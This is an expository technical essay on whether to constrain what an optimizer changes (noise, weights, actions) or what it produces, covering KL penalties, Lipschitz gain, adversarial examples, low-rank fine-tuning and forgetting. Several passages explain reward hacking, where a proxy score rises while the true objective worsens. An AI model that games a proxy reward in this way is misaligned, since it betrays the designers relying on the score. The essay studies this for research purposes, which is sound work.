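# Constraining what an optimizer may change versus constraining what it produces

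## Where a limit on an optimizer can be placed

An optimizer is any procedure that repeatedly adjusts something to raise a score. Examples include a training run that sets a neural network's weights, a search over inputs to a trained network, and an agent choosing the actions that earn it the most reward. Given enough steps, optimizers find high-scoring results that nobody wanted, so engineers limit how far an optimizer may go. Engineers can restrict the *control variable*, which the optimizer adjusts directly, or the *outcome*, which results from the adjustment.

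A text-to-image diffusion model starts from a vector of random numbers, the latent noise, and cleans it up step by step into a picture. The weights, prompt and noise together determine the picture. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, leave the weights alone and adjust only the noise. Their method generates a picture, scores it, works out which small change to the noise would raise the score, makes that change and repeats. One such score is the Aesthetic Score, a program's estimate of how beautiful a picture is. When Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, ran this method on the prompt "generate an image of a fly", the picture scored high but did not show a fly.

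Both groups wanted to prevent this, but they put the limit in different places. Tang and colleagues limit the noise by penalizing vectors that an ordinary random draw would be very unlikely to produce. Zhai and colleagues limit the images by penalizing the distance between those the adjusted noise tends to give and those the original noise tends to give. They object to limiting the noise because a tiny change in it can produce a markedly different image, so the optimizer can stay within the limit and still produce an image without the fly.

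### From weights to effects on the world

The choice between constraining what an optimizer may change and constraining what it produces comes up at every step between a model's weights and its effects on the world. For example, a language model might work as an agent on somebody's computer. Training changes the model's weights. The weights and the prompt together determine the *output distribution*, which is the probability of each text the model could write. Sampling from that distribution gives an action, such as a command that deletes a folder. The action changes the state of the computer, and that change has wider effects, such as leaving a clinic unable to open its appointment list.

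Each step on this path is an outcome of the step before it and a control variable for the step after it, so which term applies depends on the result someone is concerned with. A cap on the agent's actions limits an outcome for whoever trains the agent, but for someone concerned about the clinic it limits a control variable, and it may or may not protect the patients.

An optimizer can also act at an intermediate stage of generation. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that steer a frozen image generator toward a higher score by adjusting the noise, the numerical encoding of the prompt, or the negative prompt (a description of what the picture should avoid). The paper's own method intervenes later, treating the network's prediction at each denoising step as a free variable. The network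 then supplies a starting point but no longer constrains the result. This is faster because it doesn't require computing gradients through the network, but the picture can drift away from anything the network would have made. Zhang and colleagues identify reward hacking as the consequence, so they pull the early predictions partway back toward the network's own after every adjustment.

### Measuring how far the outcome has moved

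The *base model* is the model before optimization, and *drift* is the distance between its outcome distribution, Q, and the distribution after optimization, P. Work on this subject mostly uses three measures of that distance.

The *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, with the average taken under P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)]

With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The order of the two distributions matters, and swapping them generally gives a different number. *Total variation*, or TV, is half the sum of the absolute differences:

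TV(P,Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

This equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any single event. The *chi-squared divergence* squares the differences and divides by the base probability:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ [P(x) − Q(x)]²/Q(x)

The course notes *f-Divergence* present KL divergence, total variation (TV) and chi-squared divergence as averages under Q of a function of the ratio t = P(x)/Q(x). The function is t ln t for KL, ½|t − 1| for TV and (t − 1)² for chi-squared.

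Now suppose (the numbers are invented) that the base model leaves the fly out of 10% of its pictures and the optimized one leaves it out of 50%. There are two outcomes, so Q = (0.9, 0.1) and P = (0.5, 0.5). Then:

- KL = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.51 nats
- TV = ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.40
- χ² = 0.16/0.9 + 0.16/0.1 = 0.18 + 1.60 = 1.78

TV is the easiest to interpret. A value of 0.40 means that no event's probability has risen by more than 40 percentage points. KL bounds the same change more loosely through Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), which here allows a shift of up to 51 percentage points.

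The measures give different results for rare outputs. For example, the base model might produce some odd picture once in a thousand draws, and optimization might raise that to one in ten.

| Probability under the base model | Probability after optimization | KL (nats) | TV | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 1.78 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 9.81 |

The second change is smaller than the first when measured by KL or TV, but more than five times as large when measured by chi-squared. The odd picture has become a hundred times more likely, and KL includes only the logarithm of that factor, about 4.6, while chi-squared includes the full factor. KL never exceeds chi-squared (because ln t ≤ t − 1), so a cap on chi-squared also caps KL, but a cap on KL does not cap chi-squared.

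### Proxy rewards, and why distance from the base model matters

This distance is worth measuring because the score is almost never exactly what the designer wants. A *proxy reward* is a measurable score that stands in for the true objective, and *reward hacking* is raising the proxy reward while the true objective gets worse. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes this happening in image generation, where the scores go up and people judge the pictures to be worse.

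*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates what makes a score a reasonable proxy with a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of many human drivers. The true objective is to shorten everyone's total commute. A designer might reasonably reward average speed, because in ordinary traffic higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The paper defines a proxy as a reward function that correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that a *base policy* encounters, where a policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Reward hacking then means optimizing such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy had.

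The definition's correlation requirement excludes the true reward with its sign flipped, which also leads to disaster under optimization but which nobody would call a hacked proxy. Earlier work by Skalse and others asked when a proxy is unhackable and found that it has to be the true reward up to a change of scale, which doesn't help anyone with a real proxy. Laidlaw's threshold for hacking is stricter than ordinary usage, though. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts any systematic shift toward outputs that raise the proxy and degrade the real objective. That includes the case where a model improves for a while and then declines without sinking below its starting point, which Laidlaw's definition excludes.

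Either way, distance matters because people checked the proxy in one region and the optimizer is moving out of it. A language model's reward model usually learns from human judgments of responses that a reference model wrote. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the optimized model can drift out of the region those judgments cover and into one where the reward model is inaccurate. Zhai and colleagues explain the missing fly the same way: reward models learn to judge the kinds of images that generators normally make, and noise optimization produces other kinds. Laidlaw's definition explicitly allows the proxy and the true reward to disagree by any amount wherever the base policy rarely or never goes.

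Drift is still only an indirect measure of harm. A model can move far from its base and be better, or stay close and do harm if the proxy was wrong about something the base model already does fairly often. When drift is small, the optimized model mostly produces the kinds of outputs that someone has already examined.

### Reward minus a penalty for drift

The standard way to write a limit on drift into the objective is to charge for it. Let π₀ be the base model's output distribution, π the new one and r the proxy reward. The optimizer maximizes

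E_π[r(x)] − α KL(π‖π₀)

which is the expected reward minus α times the KL divergence to the base model. (Many papers write β for α.) The constant α is a price: how much reward it takes to justify one nat of drift. In the training of a language model the weights are the control variable here and the output distribution is the outcome, so the penalty falls on the outcome.

The objective is widely used. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that it has the same form whether the reward comes from human preferences or an automatic correctness check, and *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) gives it as the general method for training image generators on a reward.

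Without the penalty, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, the best possible model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. This happens even when the reward is perfect. With the penalty, the best distribution is the base distribution reweighted by an exponential of the reward:

π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/α)/Z

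where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short, and Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, obtains it without calculus. Substituting the formula for π\* into the definition of KL and rearranging shows that, for every π,

E_π[r] − α KL(π‖π₀) = α ln Z − α KL(π‖π\*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* maximizes the objective. The usual textbook derivation, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) follows, sets the derivative with respect to each output's probability to zero and gives the same result. Dymetman traces the formula back through control theory to the Boltzmann distribution of physics, and remarks that people fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it independently.

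Suppose that in the fly example the beauty score happens to be higher for empty backgrounds, so the proxy reward is 1 for a picture without the fly and 0 for one with it. With α = 0.455, exp(1/α) equals 9. The base weights of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.9 × 1 and 0.1 × 9, which normalize to a 50–50 split, as before. This distribution has an expected reward of 0.5 and a drift penalty of 0.455 × 0.51 = 0.23, for a net of 0.27, compared with 0.10 for the unchanged base model. Dropping the fly from every picture gives the full reward of 1 but a drift penalty of 1.05, for a net of −0.05, so total collapse is no longer worthwhile. Halving α raises the share of pictures without the fly to 90%, while multiplying the original α by ten lowers it to about 12%.

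The penalty therefore moderates the hack without correcting it. At every finite α, the formula gives extra weight to whatever the proxy overrates, and the designer chooses only how much. The formula also cannot introduce new outputs, since any output with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability.

### The case for limiting the control variable anyway

Even when the outcome is what matters, there are good reasons to limit the control variable instead, and the first is that its changes are easier to compute. Subtracting the old value from the new one shows how far a weight, a pixel or a noise vector has moved. Measuring how far a distribution of images has moved requires the probability of particular images under the generator, which fast image generators do not provide. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Noise Hypernetworks* that this calculation involves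 determinants of enormous matrices of derivatives and is usually infeasible. They train a small network to correct the noise. The KL divergence between corrected and ordinary noise is then roughly half the average squared length of the correction, provided the correction varies slowly from one noise vector to the next. In *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, Kim, Kim and Ye (2026) replace this approximation with a strict upper bound on the noise divergence, which also requires only the size of the average correction that their network predicts. Zhai and colleagues limit the images, but they cannot compute their penalty and use an estimate built from the generator's internal predictions.

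Language models are an exception to the argument about compute. A language model computes the probability of each text as it writes it, so the KL divergence of its outputs can be estimated by averaging log-ratios over samples. That is a large part of why the penalty on outputs became routine for text. The advantage disappears when the limit is on the states an agent visits and the actions it takes, because Laidlaw and colleagues had to train an additional network to estimate how far these had moved.

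Limits on actions and limits on outcomes also differ in when they can be applied. A controller can clip the force of a robot arm before the motor turns, but it has to predict where the glass on the table will end up or measure it afterwards. Predicting it requires a model of the arm, the table and the glass, and that model may be wrong in exactly the situations an optimizer seeks out. Capping the force requires no such model, but it doesn't guarantee that the glass stays on the table.

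How much a limit on the control variable also limits outcomes can be stated as a question that proofs and experiments can settle. Let u₀ be the original value of the control variable, and let the limit allow any value u within a distance ε of it. Each u produces an outcome distribution P_u. The question is how far P_u can drift from P_u₀ when u stays within the limit.

The largest drift matters because an optimizer looks for the direction in which the score rises fastest, and in that direction the outcome may change hundreds of times more than it typically would. Random trials therefore reveal little about the largest drift. If a proof bounds the drift by an amount that falls toward zero as ε does, the limit on the control variable is also a limit on the outcome. To rule out such a bound, one has to show that the largest drift stays above some fixed amount however small ε becomes. A single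 example of large drift at one tiny ε does not rule it out, because the drift might still vanish at smaller ε, but it does show that a limit of that size fails to keep the outcome close.

Zhai and colleagues argue that, in image generators, noise vectors that are close together do not necessarily produce images that are close together. Eyring and colleagues show that the divergence between two noise distributions is always at least as large as the divergence between the resulting image distributions. The two results are compatible because the first concerns the distance between individual noise vectors, while the second concerns the divergence between whole distributions.

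## How a small permitted change produces a large outcome

A tiny change to latent noise can produce a markedly different picture only if something between the noise and the picture amplifies the change. This amplification, called the *gain*, is the size of the change in the outcome divided by the size of the change in the control variable. Gain depends on the starting point and the direction of the change, so one system has many gains, and a limit on the change has to account for the largest gain an optimizer can reach.

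### Gain through a stack of layers

The *Lipschitz constant* of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L ‖u − v‖

holds for every pair of inputs u and v, where the double bars denote the length of a vector. A change of size d therefore moves the output by at most L × d. If L is 50, a change of 0.01 moves the output by at most 0.5. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with a known constant, describe L as the worst-case gain.

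In an image classifier, the control variable is the input picture and the outcome is the list of scores for the possible classes. The picture passes through a chain of layers, whose constants multiply. The first layer turns a change of size d into one of at most L₁d, and the second turns that into one of at most L₂L₁d. Ten layers that each double a change can together multiply it by 1,024.

For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, the Lipschitz constant is the matrix's largest singular value, the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, calculated an upper bound on this constant for each of the eight weight layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier. The bounds run from 2.75 to 11, but their product is about 790,000.

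Transformers, the networks behind language models, have a further source of gain because they add each block's output to its input. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) points out that each addition can double the gain even if the block has a gain of 1, since a block that returns x unchanged gives x + x. Over 24 such additions, the factor can reach about 17 million. The paper instead uses a weighted average of input and output, whose gain does not exceed 1 if the block's does not.

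### Why random tests miss the largest gain

Take a linear map on 1,000 dimensions that stretches one direction 100 times and leaves the lengths of the other 999 unchanged. In a random direction its root-mean-square gain is

√[(100² + 999 × 1²)/1000] ≈ 3.3

because a random direction points almost entirely along the 999 harmless ones. Even the best of a million random trials would typically reach a gain of only about 16. An optimizer, by contrast, follows the gradient. The gradient of the squared output length weights the dangerous direction 10,000 times as heavily as each of the others, so from a typical random start it already points almost exactly along it. One step is enough to find a gain of nearly 100.

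Szegedy and colleagues found the same gap on images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Optimized changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, but left 51% of them correctly classified.

An optimizer doesn't need full control to benefit from this. In the linear example, a search restricted to ten randomly chosen directions typically finds a gain of about 10. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves a corresponding result for classifiers with nearly flat decision boundaries. Random noise must be larger than the smallest change that alters the classification, by a factor that grows with the number of input dimensions, but an optimizer restricted to a random 1% of those dimensions needs a change only about ten times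 the smallest one.

### Repetition over time

Let x be how far a system has strayed from its target, such as the tilt of a balancing robot, and let a be the action that an agent adds at each step. The actions are the control variable, with a cap of 0.01 on their size, and x is the outcome. Suppose that x starts at zero and follows

x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) + a(t)

If the agent pushes by 0.01 in the same direction every time, then after 100 steps

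x = 0.01 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁹⁹) = 0.01 × (1.1¹⁰⁰ − 1)/0.1 ≈ 1,378

The pushes themselves add up to only 1. The first accounts for about 125 of the final value because the system has multiplied it by 1.1 ninety-nine times. Even pushes of random sign give a root-mean-square distance of about 300, so a large outcome doesn't require a clever optimizer.

If 1.1 is replaced with 0.9, x never exceeds 0.1, because the effect of each push fades over time. Control engineers call this system stable and the first one unstable, even though both have the same cap on actions.

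Even in a stable system, x can grow without limit if the actions depend on x and nothing caps them. If a policy responds to x with an action of 0.2x, the next value is 0.9x + 0.2x = 1.1x, and the stable system behaves like the unstable one. The policy looks harmless near the target because it adds only 0.0002 at x = 0.001. A hard cap of 0.01 on the action would still hold x to 0.1, but checking that a policy is close to correct in some states does not cap its actions in others.

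*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies this problem for policies that learn to copy an expert from recordings. It constructs stable systems in which any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors that grow exponentially with the number of steps, relative to the best error achievable on the recorded states. The proof uses two systems that cannot be told apart from the recordings, where the right corrections for one destabilize the other. In the simulations, the errors from doing nothing or acting at random faded, and eventually became smaller than those of any learned policy. The learned errors grew less when the policies predicted several actions at a time. If the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth.

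### Small differences at every word

For discrete choices such as words, small differences accumulate more slowly. The control variable is now the probability of each next word, and the outcome is the distribution of whole texts. Suppose that the base policy never writes a certain word, while the new policy writes it with probability 0.001 at each step and otherwise follows the base. The TV at any single step is 0.001. Over 1,000 steps, the probability of writing the word at least once is

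1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Under the base policy it is zero, so the TV between the two distributions of texts is 0.63.

No other arrangement with the same per-step limit gives more. To see why, run both policies side by side, coupling their random choices so that they agree as often as possible. As long as the two texts match, the next words differ with probability at most 0.001, so the texts match to the end with probability at least 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰. TV cannot exceed the probability that they differ. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove a simpler bound, which is the sum of the per-step TVs averaged over texts from the base policy. Here that sum is 1, which rules out nothing because TV never exceeds 1. (Policy-improvement bounds can grow even faster, with the square of the text's length, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region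 Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out.)

KL divergence adds up exactly. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, so the log-ratio of two policies' probabilities for that text is a sum over words. Averaging under the new policy π gives the chain rule

KL(π‖π₀) = Σₜ E_π[KL(π(·|sₜ)‖π₀(·|sₜ))]

where sₜ is the prompt and the text so far. A cap of κ nats at every step therefore allows up to Tκ nats over T steps.

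How much a given per-step TV matters depends on which words gain the probability. Both changes below have a TV of 0.001 at each step:

| Change in one word's probability at each step | KL per step (nats) | KL over 1,000 steps | TV over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 50.1% | 0.000002 | 0.002 | 0.025 |
| From 0.001% to 0.101% | 0.0037 | 3.7 | 0.63 |

The common word appears about 501 times instead of 500, a change much smaller than the ordinary variation of about 16. The rare word goes from appearing in 1% of texts to 64%.

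### When a limit on the control variable is enough

Suppose again that a limit allows every u within distance ε of the original value u₀, and write D(u) for the size of the resulting change in the outcome. If someone has proved that

D(u) ≤ G × ‖u − u₀‖ for every permitted u

then the change in the outcome never exceeds Gε. Keeping it below a tolerance τ means setting ε to τ/G. For the unstable system over 100 steps, with the largest action as the measure of distance, G is about 137,800, so keeping x below 1 requires a cap of about 0.000007 on each action. For the stable system G is 10 and a cap of 0.1 is enough.

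A bound on the change in outcome has to account for the local gain throughout the permitted region. On a straight line from u₀ to u, each short step changes the outcome by at most the local gain times the step's length, so the total change is at most the largest local gain on the line times the total distance. A measurement at u₀ leaves out the rest of the line. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) give the Lipschitz constant as the largest local gain anywhere in the domain, so the largest value in a sample of points is only a lower bound on it.

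*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows that a bound estimated by sampling can be badly wrong. The CLEVER score measures a classifier's robustness by estimating its gain near an input from gradients at random nearby points. Goodfellow inserts a function that rounds its input to one of 255 levels per unit, with short, steep ramps between levels. The classifier works almost as before and is about as easy to fool, but nearly every sampled gradient is zero, so its CLEVER score indicates high robustness.

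The bound can grow with the square root of the distance, as in Pinsker's inequality, rather than in proportion to it. But without some known upper bound over the whole region, a limit on the control variable may keep the outcome close but can't be relied on to do so.

G also has to be small relative to the change in the outcome that matters. Brau and colleagues state this for classifiers: if the highest class score exceeds the second-highest by a margin m, no change to the input shorter than m/(√2 L) can alter the predicted class. With a margin of 3, that distance is 2.1 when L = 1 and 0.0000027 when L = 790,000. Dividing every score by 10 would reduce both L and the margin tenfold, so the safe distance would stay the same.

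### No bound, or a bound too loose to use

If the unstable system runs indefinitely, no finite G exists, because any nonzero cap on the actions eventually lets x reach any value. A finite G does exist over 100 steps, so the remedy is to limit the running time or stabilize the system.

Self-attention lets a transformer combine information from different tokens (words or parts of words). *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that the standard version also has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. A case with two tokens, represented by the numbers h and R, shows why. The output for the first token is a weighted average of h and R, with weights proportional to exp(h²) and exp(hR). At h = 0 the weights are equal, and the local gain with respect to h is ½ + R²/4, which is 25.5 for R = 10 and about 2,500 for R = 100.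 The gain grows with the square of R because R determines both how fast the weights shift and how far apart the averaged values are.

Restricting the inputs to a bounded region can restore a limit on the gain. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves that if every token's vector has length at most R, self-attention has a finite Lipschitz constant (its maximum gain) that grows at most like the square root of the number of tokens. Layer normalization, which divides a layer's values by their standard deviation, instead needs that standard deviation to stay above some positive minimum, because its gain grows without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains. Designers can also replace the component. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) introduces a transformer whose gain with respect to the token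 being processed is provably at most 1, for any fixed context.

In other cases a finite bound exists but is far too large to be useful. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) shows that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so engineers often use the product of the layers' constants instead. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compares calculated bounds with the largest gains found by sampling. For a trained AlexNet, the calculated bound is 2,510 and the largest sampled gain is 0.0073. For GoogLeNet, a deeper classifier, the figures are about 10¹³ and 0.048. Part of the gap arises because a layer may stretch most in a direction that the previous layer cannot produce. If two layers each stretch a single direction tenfold, the product of their constants is 100, but the true gain is only 10 when those directions are perpendicular.

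Khromov and Singh found a gap of about 40 orders of magnitude for ResNet50, another image classifier. They argue that the true gain on realistic images lies near the lower figure, because deliberately difficult mixtures of images raised the sampled gains of a smaller network by less than a factor of two. That is reasonable evidence about realistic images, but it doesn't bound the gain an optimizer could find on other inputs. The enormous upper figure isn't evidence of danger either, since, as Szegedy and colleagues note, such a bound can rule out adversarial examples if it is small but can't show that they exist.

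Building a network with a small bound can work, but it may reduce accuracy, depending on the task. Newhouse and colleagues trained two small image classifiers to about 45% accuracy, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8, and the one with the smaller bound withstood larger adversarial changes. With a language model of 145 million parameters, they had to choose between a small bound and the accuracy of an ordinary model. A version with a bound of 10 predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴, although no internal value exceeded 160 in a test on 393,000 tokens. With that bound, guaranteeing an output change below 1 would require limiting the input change to 10⁻²⁶⁴.

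## Limits on a model's weights

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on a narrower task. It changes the model's weights but not its inputs, so the weights are the control variable and the model's output distribution is the outcome. To keep a fine-tuned model close to the base model, engineers limit how many weights change, how far the weights move, or the rank of the update to each layer. None of these limits bounds how far the output distribution drifts unless it also accounts for how strongly the outputs react to the weights that change.

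### Count, distance and rank

The usual measures of distance are the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L1 distance, which is the sum of their absolute values. Rank takes a little more explaining. A layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, and fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW. If ΔW has rank 1, it is the product of a column a and a row b, and

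ΔW x = a (b·x)

A rank-1 update computes one number from the input, b·x, and adds that multiple of a fixed vector to the output. A rank-r update does this with r pairs of vectors. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to fine-tune with less compute and memory, freezes W and trains only an adapter, made up of the two thin factors of ΔW = AB. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 adapter has only 8,192 trainable numbers but can change all 16.8 million weights.

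A tight limit on one measure of change can still allow large changes by other measures. Suppose that every weight in this matrix changes by 0.001, which gives an L2 distance of about 4.1 whatever the signs of the changes. If all the changes are positive, the update has rank 1 and its spectral norm (its largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any input) is also 4.1. If the signs are random, the update almost certainly has full rank and its spectral norm is only about 0.13. The rank-1 update has 32 times the spectral norm, even though both updates change the same number of weights and have the same L2 distance. In general, an update of rank r and L2 length F has a spectral norm between F/√r and F, so at a fixed distance a lower rank concentrates the change in fewer directions.

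An edit can satisfy all three limits and still ruin a language model. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu et al., 2024) reports that setting a single weight to zero, out of billions, could destroy a model's ability to write text. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, rose by three orders of magnitude, and accuracy on benchmarks fell to the level of guessing. The edit changes one weight, has rank 1 and moves the model's weights only as far as the size of that weight. Yu and colleagues locate these super weights with one pass through the model, so a designer could freeze them, but that would protect against only one kind of harmful edit.

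### What 13 numbers can change

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank the adapter much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, starts from the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix. The r input directions that the layer amplifies most form the matrix V, the corresponding output directions form U, and the amplification factors form Σ. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, trains a small r × r matrix that recombines these directions. TinyLoRA builds that small matrix from fixed random matrices P₁ to P_u and trains only their coefficients:

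W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

Several layers can share the same coefficients, so the whole model can have as few as one trainable value. Each value still affects every matrix that uses it, and the construction doesn't limit how large the value can be.

Morris and colleagues raised the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, by training 13 coefficients that occupy 26 bytes. They used reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The paper gives two baselines for the untrained model, 76% in the text and 88.2% in a table of six mathematics benchmarks, so the improvement is either 15 points or about three. The table takes its baselines from another group's work and lists 76.0% for the smaller three-billion-parameter model.

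The average over the six benchmarks is better evidence. It rose from 40.3 to 50.1 when training adjusted 13 coefficients, and to 55.2 when training adjusted all 7.6 billion weights, so the 13 coefficients were enough for about two thirds of the full improvement. This is a large change in ability, but it does not measure drift from the base model. Morris and colleagues plot a negligible KL divergence during training, but it compares the copy of the model that generates answers with the copy that learns from them, so it does not measure that drift either.

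Training only a few coefficients limits how much a model can memorize. Thirteen 16-bit numbers have at most 2²⁰⁸ settings, far too few to store a training set. That may be why supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers, reached only 83% on GSM8K with 13 coefficients and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT has to absorb every detail of the examples, relevant or not, while the reward in RL identifies what matters. But limiting the number of reachable models does not limit how far they can be from the base model.

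### Large distances that change nothing

Distance has a different defect, which a network with two weights is enough to show. Let

f(x) = w₂ ReLU(w₁x)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. For any c > 0, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z), so multiplying w₁ by c and dividing w₂ by c leaves f exactly as it was. Starting from w₁ = w₂ = 1 and taking c = 1,000 gives the weights 1,000 and 0.001. The network has moved a distance of 999 and computes the same output for every input. Since c can be any positive number, no distance is too large to be harmless, and a cap on distance forbids most of these equivalent networks.

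The two versions also respond differently to the same cap, even though they behave identically before any change. In the original network, lowering w₂ by 0.001 reduces the output by 0.1%. In the rescaled one, the same step reduces both w₂ and the output to zero. A radius of 0.001 is therefore strict for the original network but useless for the rescaled one.

Plain gradient descent doesn't move along such harmless directions, because the loss is constant along them and the gradient has no component there. So for fine-tuning, the main problem with a cap on distance is probably the second one, that the same radius allows very different amounts of drift depending on how the network divides its scale between layers.

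### How well weight distance predicts forgetting

When a model learns a new task, it often gets worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, noticed that models fine-tuned with RL forgot less than models fine-tuned with SFT, even when both performed equally well on the new task. To explain the gap, they looked for the measure of change that best predicts how much a model forgets.

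Shenfeld and colleagues built a small test, ParityMNIST, so that they could run many trials with little compute. A network is given a picture of a handwritten digit, and any answer with the same parity counts as correct, so for a 4 it can answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Many different output distributions therefore achieve perfect accuracy, and they lie at different distances from the base model. The researchers trained a three-layer network on 500 of these pictures and 500 pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST collection. They then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

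They compared RL with and without a KL penalty, and SFT with three sets of labels. One set labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another drew the labels at random from two even and two odd digits. The "oracle" set drew labels from the distribution closest to the base model's own among all those with perfect accuracy. With 15 learning rates and checkpoints taken during training, this came to about 500 runs for each of the five methods. For each candidate measure they fitted a quadratic curve to the amount of forgetting and calculated R², the share of the variation that the curve accounts for:

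| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL from the base to the new model (forward) | 0.96 |
| KL from the new model to the base (reverse) | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |
| Weight change, L2, weighted by each weight's effect on the output probabilities (Fisher weighting) | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
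| Change in internal activations, L1 | 0.52 |
| Change in internal activations, L2 | 0.55 |

All the output measures are computed on the new task, so predicting forgetting with them requires no data from the old one. The forward KL averages over the base model's outputs. The penalty in the standard objective is the reverse KL, which predicts forgetting almost as well. The L2 distance between output distributions did slightly worse than two of the weight measures, so the table doesn't show that every output measure predicts forgetting better than every weight measure.

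The oracle labels are a more direct test than the correlations. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL, although SFT on arbitrary labels caused the most. Shenfeld and colleagues also used SFT to copy an RL-trained model, and the copy showed the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as the original. Both results suggest that forgetting depends on the model's final distribution rather than on the training algorithm.

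They also trained a three-billion-parameter language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. The RL runs rewarded correct answers and had no KL penalty. They measured forgetting as the drop in scores on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, factual accuracy and programming. RL left these scores nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them substantially. Forward KL predicted the forgetting with an R² of 0.71, and they attribute the shortfall from 0.96 to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. The figures for weight changes come only from ParityMNIST, so there are none for a model of this size.

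Neither the number of weights changed nor the rank of the updates could explain the gap between RL and SFT. Earlier work had reported that RL changes only a small share of a model's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to bfloat16, a number format with so few digits that a small update can round to no change. Training in 32-bit precision gave equally good models, but the updates were no longer sparse. Every method they tried also produced full-rank updates.

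These correlations come from trials that didn't restrict the weights, so they don't show what a strict cap would have done. A cap could help even if distance predicts forgetting poorly across a wide range. But Shenfeld and colleagues also saw forgetting after small weight changes, and large weight changes without forgetting, which is what one would expect if the gain varies greatly with direction. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues describe those directions more specifically in *The Path Not Taken* (2025). They found that RL with automatically checkable rewards mostly avoids the weights tied to a matrix's largest singular values and leaves those values nearly unchanged, while SFT targets those weights, so two updates of equal length can do very different amounts of damage.

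### Challenges to the KL result

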